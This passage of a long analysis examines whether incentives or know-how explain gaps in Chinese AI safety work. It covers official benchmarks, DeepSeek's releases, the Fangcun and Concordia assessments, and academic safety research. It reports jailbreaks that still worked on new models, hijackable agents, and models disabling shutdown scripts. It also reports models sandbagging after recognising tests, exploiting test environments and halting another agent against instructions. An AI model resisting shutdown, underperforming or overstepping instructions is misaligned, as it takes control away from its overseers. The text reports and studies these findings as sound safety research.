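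Other parts of the safety shortfall have little to do with refusals. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon requires experts, realistic tasks and a way to draw out the model's full ability, and a bank of political questions provides none of these. The content test's pass mark of 90% clean answers is also too low for this purpose, because a model that gave working weapon instructions one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. A list of forbidden subjects also doesn't help train an agent to let people interrupt it, because that problem appears during long tasks.

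By defining the risks, setting test sizes and working with institutions that published free questions, the state made compliance more valuable (raising B in the adoption rule) and easier (lowering C). Chinese companies did well on politics when they had both a reason to comply and a ready-made method, so their results do not show that a reason alone would have been enough.

For simple refusals, this evidence might be twice as likely if the main cause is incentives as if it is know-how. For dangerous-capability tests and human control of agents, the evidence is almost equally likely either way. A likelihood ratio of about 1.3 seems fair for the shortfall as a whole, which would raise the probability that incentives are the main cause from 64% to about 70%.

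### CAICT's tests and anonymous results

Some official testing in China also goes beyond the required question banks. CAICT, the government-affiliated institute, published its first safety benchmark in April 2024. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the benchmark included categories called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to what Western researchers call loss of control.

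CAICT has kept up its testing better than other Chinese organisations. In mid-2025, Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, found that SuperCLUE-Safety had not added models since January 2024 and that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Flames benchmark had not changed since December 2023. CAICT was still publishing results every quarter. Its update for early 2025 covered only hallucination (inventing false information), so Ding concluded that the scope was shrinking. He later withdrew that conclusion because he had overlooked CAICT's detailed tests of models that write code.

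Those coding tests, which CAICT released in July 2025, covered 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI gives the results by risk class.

| Risk class | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models tested were medium or high risk. CAICT reported most results without naming the models, but only four were below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high. The published results don't show whether DeepSeek's two models were among the safest or the most dangerous.

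CAICT also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model of 2025 rose by 200% under attack, but did not name the model. In a test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories. All 15 models in its hallucination tests invented information more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

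Because the test results are anonymous, customers and journalists cannot compare a company with its rivals. The company may learn about its own faults, which makes them easier to fix, but it has little more reason to fix them. This makes anonymous testing similar to the sharing programme in the earlier example, which lowered C and left B unchanged. Anonymity might persuade companies to take part that would otherwise stay away, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a model that did badly in July 2025 had a better successor. That check would provide useful evidence on whether know-how alone leads to improvement.

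The 2026 round could change this, because CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise results. It covers coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones, automated tests of agents, and how much coding AI does on its own. But a company that does badly might receive no certificate, and outsiders could not tell it from a company that never applied.

The industry ministry is building its own benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that on 13 July 2026 one of the ministry's research centres invited companies and experts to help, with applications due the next day. The benchmark will cover six areas: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will also cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, which the centre helped to draft.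 The plan includes resistance to jailbreaks, which the required question banks test poorly, but dangerous capabilities are not among the six areas.

### What the law leaves out

No Chinese rule requires developers to test a model because it is very capable or was trained with a great deal of computing power. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules, says China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Zhang says it relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

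Agents are another gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares several legal systems and concludes that China's system controls model output more completely than any other but does not cover agents. That is starting to change. The revised Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment, and regulators are preparing a mandatory security standard for agents, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026).

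A comprehensive AI law could have filled both gaps. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023, but the government shelved it in 2025. The government has since announced a plan for legislation on the full life cycle of AI. Such a law could cover development as well as services offered to the public, and so apply to models that a company uses only internally.

For now, the most detailed official treatment of frontier risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the standards body TC260 released on 14 September 2026. It warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It also mentions cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed after recognising a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. The framework covers cyberattacks by autonomous agents and AI that improves itself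 as well. It notes that users can remove the safeguards of open-weight models and that developers cannot update every copy.

Companies and research institutes helped write the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is therefore implausible that the Chinese industry as a whole is unaware of these risks. But knowing that a model can hide its abilities is much easier than designing a test that reveals them, so the framework provides little evidence about developers' tacit skill.

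The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describes it as guidance that regulators can still use to assess companies. If they do, companies would have more incentive to test before any law required it. Wen also expects companies that follow the framework to earn more trust from users.

The direction of policy makes this fairly plausible. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that Beijing regulates step by step and has shifted its focus this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. The national standard began as a technical document in February 2024, according to CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, more than a year before the government issued it as a standard. But the framework's first priority is still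 to promote innovation, so officials may be slow to add duties that would delay new models.

### If testing for frontier risk became binding

Suppose a new law required every developer to test its most capable models for cyberattack skills, help with biological weapons and resistance to human control. If incentives are the main cause of the shortfall, the large companies should comply within months, at first with public benchmarks and existing tools. Their tests would cover few risks beyond those listed in the law, much as R1's restrictions are strict on politics and lax elsewhere. If a lack of know-how is the main cause, many companies would miss the deadline or submit poor tests. Cyberattack tests would come first, since public benchmarks exist, and biological tests would lag for as long as the government kept the necessary knowledge from developers.

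If regulators again supplied definitions and questions along with the duty to test, quick compliance would fit both explanations, a lack of know-how and a lack of incentives. The most useful period to watch would be the months between the law's announcement and the release of official test material. If companies began serious testing in those months, that would show they had mainly lacked a reason to do it. If they waited for the material, they might lack the skill, but they might also just want to avoid doing the work twice.

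The quality of the results would also help show whether companies lack skill or incentives. An outside body such as CAISI could test the same open-weight models and compare its findings with the companies' own. A company trying to pass with little effort would mostly make its model look safer than it was, while one short of skill would sometimes also overstate the danger, for example by mistaking publicly available chemistry for a real step towards a weapon.

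The law's threshold for coverage would matter as much as the tests it requires. If the law used the same computing threshold as California's and New York's laws, it might cover few Chinese models or none. Companies would then have little new reason to test, and their failure to test would not show whether they had the skill to do it. A threshold based on measured capability would cover more models, but someone would have to measure the capability first.

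## DeepSeek's releases before and after criticism

Outsiders have tested DeepSeek's models since January 2025, and the company has released new versions often enough for later testers to check what changed. No other Chinese developer has as full a public record of criticism and response. The order of events in the table does not prove that one event caused the next.

| Date | Criticism or test | DeepSeek's next documented step |
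|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Testers jailbreak R1 easily, and several governments restrict the app | Revises its privacy policy for South Korea by April |
| February–July 2025 | Reviewers for the journal Nature ask about safety tests of R1 | Adds a safety evaluation to the paper |
| September 2025 | CAISI finds DeepSeek-based agents easy to hijack | Releases a preview of V4 in April 2026 without safety documentation |
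| May 2026 | An old jailbreak still works on V4 Pro | Releases a safer V4 Pro in August |
| October 2026 | Fangcun AI finds that V4.1 Flash often disables shutdown software | Gives no immediate comment |
| November 2026 | Concordia AI finds the August V4 Pro safer but still easy to jailbreak | Publishes a risk policy on 3 December, which is gone from its website a day later |

### Bans, jailbreaks and a journal's reviewers

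R1 drew two kinds of criticism within weeks of its release on 20 January 2025. Governments objected to how the app handled personal data, which DeepSeek stores in China. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government devices, and South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in mid-February. Security researchers criticized the model itself, which blocked none of the 50 harmful prompts Cisco tested it on.

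DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In South Korea it revised its privacy policy, and the app was back in stores by the end of April, about ten weeks after the suspension. Revising a privacy policy takes lawyers more than safety engineers, so it is not evidence of know-how, but it shows that the company can act quickly when a regulator controls access to a market it wants.

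No regulator made a similar demand about jailbreaks. The first outsiders who could insist on safety tests were the reviewers of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. According to an editorial in the journal, the original manuscript lacked information about safety tests, such as an estimate of how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. DeepSeek responded by adding a section that evaluated R1's safety and compared it with that of rival models.

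The new section covered public safety benchmarks, DeepSeek's own test questions, tests in dozens of languages and jailbreak attacks. DeepSeek rated R1 without added safeguards as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and acknowledged that jailbreaks could defeat it. R1 did much better with the company's "risk control system", which checks conversations against a list of keywords and has another DeepSeek model review the suspicious ones. The evaluation did not include tests of whether R1 could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

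DeepSeek submitted the paper in February 2025 and Nature accepted it in July, so the company needed at most five months to do the testing. The reviewers gave DeepSeek a reason to test but no method. In the adoption rule, they raised B and left C unchanged, which was enough to get DeepSeek to test. The episode is therefore cleaner evidence about incentives than China's content rules, which came with definitions and ready-made questions.

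DeepSeek then launched V4 in April 2026 without safety documentation, SemiAnalysis found. The company still knew how to run public benchmarks, and it had time for other kinds of testing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, compares V4 Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on functional and creative writing in Chinese, and compares two ways of searching the web on 869 questions. The most natural explanation is that nobody DeepSeek needed to satisfy was asking for safety results this time. A shortage of staff or time is also possible, since a product launch doesn't allow the months of revision that a journal paper does.

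### A private evaluation

In the same month as the Nature paper, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its models for frontier risks. According to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, details of the evaluation's scope and timing were unavailable. DeepSeek did not comment. The anonymous claim about private testing in the LessWrong post is consistent with this report, but both could come from the same person.

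If the evaluation took place, DeepSeek had some ability to test for frontier risks by 2025 and chose not to show the results. Chang and Hsiao report an explanation from Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore. She said American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly because this helps them raise money. In China, a model with a reputation for being risky has trouble winning over regulators and investors, so companies avoid publicising risks. If she is right, publishing a candid safety report does a Chinese company more harm than good, and teaching its staff to write better reports would not change that.

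### Hijacked agents and an old jailbreak

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. Agents built on them were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank that regards Chinese AI as a growing threat to American security. The ratio does not give the underlying rates, which could be 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, for example. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak on R1-0528, the May 2025 version of R1, and the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

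Four months after the first jailbreak tests, then, DeepSeek had a heavily censored model that gave way almost every time to a well-known attack.

According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the V4 Pro preview of 24 April 2026 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had seen, but was about eight months behind the American leaders. DeepSeek's own report had made the gap look smaller. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out, including one for cyberattack skills and one for software engineering.

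V4's refusals had improved, but they were still easy to bypass. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested the V4 preview through DeepSeek's developer interface for the American research group FAR.AI. The model refused all their direct harmful requests, on subjects from chemical and nuclear weapons to cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks that took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, and each succeeded at least 98% of the time. The jailbroken model lost almost none of its skill in biology, chemistry and coding.

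The quickest of the three attacks was a jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and posted on social media. It worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Making a model robust against new attacks takes skill that few developers have, but checking a new model against a published attack on the old one takes minutes, and adding such attacks to the training examples is routine. About 15 months after Cisco's test, DeepSeek had apparently either not checked or not thought the problem worth fixing.

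### Fangcun's test of V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026 and updated it on 17 October. In the week after the update, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent. AsiaOne reports that DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing power or special access. The group used the public interface between 4 and 25 October, so its earliest runs must have used an older version.

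Fangcun found V4.1 Flash safer than the earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail or give it dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs, compared with 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another long task, it stopped a second agent's program to free memory, although its instructions were to leave that agent alone.

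The drop from 39% to 2% means that the model can let people turn it off but usually fails to infer that it should unless told. An operator can fix most of this by adding a line to the instructions. Training a model to infer this unprompted is harder, because the persistence that helps an agent finish a long job also makes it work around interruptions. Fangcun's researchers thought that the model's drive to complete its task could still override its caution. Unlike the old jailbreak, this fault is therefore some evidence of missing skill, but a developer might also tolerate it because customers like agents that don't give up.

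### Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro

DeepSeek commissioned the most thorough public test of any of its models, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The report, published on 25 November, covers the version of V4 Pro released on 13 August. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome. DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. The testers saw only the model's responses to their requests and had no access to its inner workings.

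The 84-page report describes 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured dangerous abilities, 13 behaviour and seven resistance to attack. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with the April preview and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested it with and without added guardrails.

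In all five areas the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. It can help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology benchmarks it did better than the human comparison groups, and Concordia thinks it may make it easier for people with little training to troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. This help would not cover every stage of making a biological weapon. The model knows a good deal of chemistry but was not the strongest of the models compared. It had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

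Concordia found the August model substantially safer than the April one. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot, and it was much less willing to argue for harmful ideas, though still clearly more willing than the other models.

Jailbreaks remained the main weakness. When the testers adapted their attacks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, so in at least one area they apparently recovered less than half of the loss. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but the downloadable version does not include them.

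The shutdown results resemble Fangcun's, although the two groups tested different models under different conditions.

| Tester and model | Condition | Share of cases in which the model resisted shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fangcun, V4.1 Flash | Warned of shutdown | 39% |
| Fangcun, V4.1 Flash | Told to allow shutdown | 2% |
| Concordia, V4 Pro 0813 | No guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia, V4 Pro 0813 | With guardrails | 12% |

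Concordia urges caution about its 40% figure because the model often recognised that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown scenarios and in a set that puts an agent's goals in conflict with its employer's. Recognition could hide misbehaviour, as described earlier, or inflate the figure if the model treats a fictional shutdown as a puzzle to solve. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, also stresses that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests, not in live use. The testers also noticed a tendency to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, but found few actual shortcuts of this kind.

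DeepSeek's payment does not seem to have softened Concordia's findings much. Fangcun, which DeepSeek did not pay, similarly found clear progress and a shutdown problem. But DeepSeek still chose the tester, the model and the timing. DeepSeek (2026) said in its announcement of V4.1 Flash that it was phasing out V4 Pro and would send all requests for it to the newer model from 14 September. Concordia's report appeared ten weeks after that date and 104 days after V4 Pro's release. It came too late to influence the decision to release the weights, and was most useful to people who had already downloaded them.

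### A risk policy that stayed up for a day

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts each new model into one of three levels in each area. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains the levels. At L1, the model is less capable in the area than the best existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release its weights after ordinary tests. At L2, the model matches or exceeds the best open-weight model but is behind the frontier, so it needs further analysis, stricter safeguards and approval from a new ethics committee. At L3, the model has reached the frontier, and DeepSeek may release its weights only if the remaining risk is well short of the company's red lines.

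These levels are relative, so the standard loosens whenever a rival releases a stronger open-weight model. Concordia placed V4 Pro 0813 below the best open-weight models in all five areas, so under the new policy it would apparently count as L1 in each, even though its safeguards held up badly under attack. The policy does require DeepSeek to test every model it plans to release openly, with the protections of its own service removed, which would expose that weakness before the release.

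According to Zhidx's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！* (2026), DeepSeek also promised a model card for every general-purpose model, with a summary of test results and the reasons for releasing the model. If it kept that promise, the share of its releases with safety results would rise from among the lowest in the industry to nearly 100%. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from inside the company, but can invite outside experts.

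By 4 December the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), but users had saved copies. Some developers had read the policy as a sign that DeepSeek might stop releasing its weights, although the document begins by reaffirming open release. DeepSeek may have removed it because of that reaction, or to correct an error. The text shows that the company can write a framework of this kind, but after the removal it is unclear whether the company will be bound by it.

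The four risk areas suggest that European regulation may have been one motive. They closely match the four systemic risks that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out, and "systemic risk" is the AI Act's term. DeepSeek told Italy in 2025 that European law did not apply to it, but by late 2026 it was describing its risks in the categories of European law. Concordia also advertises that the European AI Office chose it for a workshop on what to require of outside evaluators.

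### Why the later models were safer

The model card on FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* describes the August version of V4 Pro as the official release, with the same basic structure as the April preview. DeepSeek therefore made the improvement mostly through further training, in 16 weeks. A company that lacked the skill to make a model safer would be unlikely to manage this so quickly, which favours the incentive explanation. But DeepSeek may always have planned to do more safety training before the official release. In that case FAR.AI's criticism in May changed little, and the company's mistake was to publish the weights of the unfinished version, which it could not take back.

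Customers who use agents may have mattered more than critics. DeepSeek promises "greatly enhanced agentic capabilities" in the model card and discusses at length how much agents cost to run in the announcement of V4.1 Flash. Fangcun found that the model was less prone to blackmail and to misusing dangerous tools, which are faults that customers will complain about. The model could still be jailbroken, but customers have no reason to complain that a stranger can do that. This pattern also fits the incentive explanation, with the pressure coming from customers instead of critics. However, pressure from customers cannot explain why the model became less willing to argue for harmful ideas. Chinese or European content rules are more likely explanations for that change.

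General progress accounts for some of the change. Concordia's own monitoring had found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving across developers, so DeepSeek might have improved without any criticism. But more capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. V4 Pro was much more capable than V3.2, and the same attack still worked on it.

DeepSeek also raised money between the April and August versions. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes the round, which founder Liang Wenfeng led in June. The money made safety work easier to afford, as Z.ai's stock market listing had for Z.ai, and a company with new investors has more to lose from a scandal.

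Hiring outside experts explains less of DeepSeek's gains than it first seems to. Concordia's assessment came after the August model, so it cannot have produced that model's gains unless Concordia and DeepSeek had worked together earlier. The assessment does suggest that DeepSeek found it easier to hire testers than to do the work itself, at least in biology. But outside tests are also more useful to readers than a company's own, which is reason enough to commission them. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that in November Tencent also had two outside firms, Fangcun and Alice, test Hy4 before release. Concordia was already testing models for frontier risks in 2025, so DeepSeek could have hired it a year sooner.

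DeepSeek responded fastest to critics who could withhold something it wanted. South Korea's regulator could keep its app out of the stores and Nature could reject its paper, and each got a change within months. Cisco, CAISI and FAR.AI could only publish bad results, and the vulnerability to jailbreaks they all described remained in November 2026. A lack of know-how alone would not explain why DeepSeek needed prompting from Nature's reviewers to add ordinary safety benchmarks. It could explain why the jailbreaks still worked, since preventing them is harder than adding results to a paper.

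DeepSeek's record on ordinary safety testing and disclosure might be two or three times as likely if incentives are the main cause as if a lack of know-how is. Its record on resisting new jailbreaks and controlling agents is about equally likely either way. If the record as a whole were 1.3 times as likely with incentives as the main cause, it would raise the probability of that explanation from 70% to about 75%. DeepSeek is only one company, and an unusual one, because few other Chinese developers have had a journal's reviewers or so many governments examine their work.

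## Chinese safety research compared with shipped models

DeepSeek's record alone cannot show what Chinese developers could do if they wanted to, because its staff may lack skills that other people in China have. Published research gives a wider view. Chinese scientists now write dozens of papers a month on the safety of advanced models, and some of these papers describe safeguards that Chinese products still lack.

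### How much research there is, and who does it

Concordia AI has tracked Chinese AI safety research since 2023. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected papers on large models or AI for science to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It found an average of six a month from spring to autumn 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next half-year. Concordia's 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

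Monthly output has therefore grown about ninefold in three years. Safety research has grown elsewhere too, so a count of Chinese papers alone cannot show whether China is catching up. Such a count also gives a minor benchmark the same weight as a method that changes how people train models.

The number of research groups Concordia considers important rose from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its researchers had guided at least three frontier-safety papers in a year, which is not many for a busy laboratory. Still, eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety author with a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference, or a place among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia concedes that such honours lag behind current work, and some may have been for research on other subjects.

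Twenty of the 28 groups in the 2026 edition are at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains its own models, co-wrote about one in ten papers. ByteDance had a team on the 2024 list, but researchers based in the United States had done the team's relevant work, so the people building ByteDance's models in China may not have had access to those researchers' tacit skill.

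Funding helps explain why universities dominate. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. Foreign non-profits can pay for work in China only through a registered office or a Chinese partner. Corvino argues that these conditions favour established institutions, while commercial safety firms depend on finding paying customers.

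Twenty university groups should produce graduates whom developers could hire. If the companies badly wanted safety skills and could not find enough, they would probably advertise many vacancies and offer high pay. Corvino's account concerns independent organisations, so it is only weak evidence that demand is low. How ByteDance staffs its new safety department, which AI Safety in China reported in October 2026, should be better evidence.

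### What the papers cover

In 2024, the most common subject of Chinese safety research was alignment, which means making a model's aims and behaviour fit what people want. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tianjin University had also published test questions on biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and power-seeking. Interpretability was the clearest gap. Concordia attributed this partly to its own counting rule, which excludes much interpretability research because the models studied are too small.

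The gap had narrowed by 2025. The papers from that summer listed by AI Safety in China include one from Zhejiang University on how jailbreaks work inside a model, and one from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance that uses internal "safety neurons" to protect a model during retraining. A 2026 issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, again covered interpretability, along with agent security. The editors select papers that interest them, so these lists cannot show what share of Chinese research is about interpretability.

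Chinese universities also have some of the biological expertise that companies may lack. Researchers at Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities, with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton, built a test from 429 toxic and viral proteins and found that jailbreaks could make protein-design models regenerate harmful proteins in up to 70% of attempts. Another Zhejiang team trained such models to avoid harmful proteins, using a database that links dangerous proteins to safe ones by their biological properties.

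Protein-design models differ from chatbots, and recognising a toxic protein is different from recognising advice that would help someone make a weapon. But Alibaba and DeepSeek could find biologists who understand AI nearby, because both companies are based in Hangzhou, as is Zhejiang University.

Chinese researchers are also actively studying loss of control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory found that over half of 21 models showed some tendency to copy themselves without authorisation. In 2026, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five open-weight models for the building blocks of loss of control.

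### From paper to product

Usually only a developer knows which methods it used to train or protect a model. Chinese developers disclose little about safety, so they may well have used academic methods without saying so. The table lists only documented uses.

| Research | Main institution | Link to a developer | Documented use by a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Peking University | None known | Alibaba used its data to test Qwen3Guard |
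| SafetyBench and ShieldLM | Tsinghua University | Group leader is an author of Z.ai's GLM-4 report | Z.ai reported GLM-4's SafetyBench scores |
| SafeWork-R1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Built on an Alibaba model | None known |
| Safe-SAIL | Renmin and Zhejiang universities | Co-authors at Alibaba | None known |
| Self-Degraded Defense | South China University of Technology | None known | None known |

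Both documented uses are tests. Running an academic test takes few resources and leaves the model unchanged, while adopting a new training method takes more skill and can make the product worse.

**Safe RLHF.** In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. Someone who compares a full answer to a dangerous question with a polite refusal has to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice, and raters differ in how they do this. In 2023 Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University asked raters separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. It used their choices to train a reward model, R, and a cost model, C, which gives harmful answers a score above zero and safe ones a score below zero. The goal of training is then to:

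maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ 0

The algorithm scores each answer as R − λC. The weight λ rises while the model's answers are too harmful on average and falls when they are safe. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question has R = 5 and C = 2, and a refusal with a helpful explanation has R = 3 and C = −1. With λ = 0.5, the detailed answer scores 4 and the refusal 3.5. If λ rises to 1, the detailed answer scores 3 and the refusal 4. Three rounds of this training cut a small model's harmful answers on the group's test prompts from 53% to about 2.5%.

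Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2 the same year, so the general approach was practical for a commercial developer. No Chinese flagship model is known to use the Peking version. The group's licence bars commercial use of its data, which would deter a careful company from training on it, but any company could have paid its own raters to answer the same two questions.

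Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua, where its co-founder Tang Jie is a professor. Huang Minlie, who leads a safety group at Tsinghua, co-wrote Z.ai's 2024 report on GLM-4. In September 2023 his group released SafetyBench, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, and nine months later Z.ai used it to compare GLM-4 with American models. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick out the safe answer, which is easier than giving a safe answer when a user is trying to trick it.

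In February 2024 the same group published ShieldLM, a guard model trained on about 14,000 labelled examples. It outputs an explanation with each verdict, and operators can add their own rules. It came out two months after Meta's Llama Guard and 19 months before Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, so the lack of a Chinese example cannot explain the delay in Alibaba's release.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory released SafeWork-R1 in July 2025. It started from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had made freely available, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason about safety before answering. Separate automatic checkers rewarded answers for safety, sound values and correct knowledge. The laboratory reported an average improvement of about 46% over the original model on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general ability. The approach resembles OpenAI's deliberative alignment, so Alibaba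 could have studied an example of that method applied to its own model.

Safe-SAIL, a paper co-written by Alibaba researchers, uses sparse autoencoders to look for safety-related features in a model's internal activity. These networks break that activity into simpler features that people can label. Some Alibaba staff therefore know one of the main interpretability tools. Its absence from products is weak evidence of neglect, because developers everywhere are still working out how to use such tools.

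**Self-Degraded Defense.** Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, a problem that particularly affects Chinese developers. This method trains a model to answer harmful questions with something irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks how to build a bomb. If an attacker then retrains the model to comply, the retraining also damages its ability to follow instructions.

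No large developer is known to use it, but waiting for a sturdier method may be sensible. American researchers published similar defences in 2024, and other researchers soon found that fairly small changes to the attacker's training could defeat some of them.

A company can use a published attack more easily than a published defence, because it only has to try the attack on its own models. By spring 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory had released a way to disguise harmful requests as computer code. Eighteen months later, CAICT published the full results of its tests of Chinese coding models. According to AI Safety in China, the models refused fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. CAICT may not have used the Shanghai attack, but the companies had plenty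 of warning that coding was a weak point.

### What scientists, officials and executives say

SemiAnalysis also reviewed 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials. Technical scientists discussed frontier risks in 86% of their texts, and officials did so in 23%. None of the officials wanted to make development conditional on safety. So the people who know most about the risks are mostly not the ones who could require companies to act on them. The 86% may overstate how worried Chinese scientists are in general, since those who do not think about frontier risk are less likely to write about AI safety.

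Other evidence fits the same pattern. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, an expert committee published a report warning that advanced AI could threaten human survival, but the official summaries of the main sessions did not address AI safety. When several American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). CAICT, whose researchers follow foreign work closely, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in 2025 because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term.

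Official attitudes may be changing. Paul Triolo, who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, called Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety there groundbreaking in Asia Society's report. Scientists also have channels to the government. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions launched in early 2025, grew out of the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a standards group and used its first meeting in 2026 to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. Academic concern may therefore reach companies through official standards before it reaches them through their own engineers.

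Company employees have also acknowledged the risks. In autumn 2025, Alibaba's Fu Hongyu and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing co-wrote an article in Science about Chinese AI regulation that mentioned "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems. About six months later, DeepSeek released V4 without safety documentation. Wu's article did not commit DeepSeek to publishing such evidence, but it makes it hard to argue that nobody there had thought of doing so.

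In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said at the World Internet Conference that AI could have a negative effect on society and that technology companies should act as "defenders" of the public. His main concern was jobs. Z.ai's leaders went further in July 2026 by promising money for interpretability, but it is too early to judge that promise.

Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to Asia Society's report, heard a different message in private conversations. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with rules they already found burdensome, and they gave little priority to loss of control. Several people blamed American chip restrictions for weak safety work, an argument that serves companies wanting more chips. Many also thought of artificial general intelligence as a system "smart enough to do human work", which makes loss of control seem a less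 natural worry.

### Why strong research can sit beside weak products

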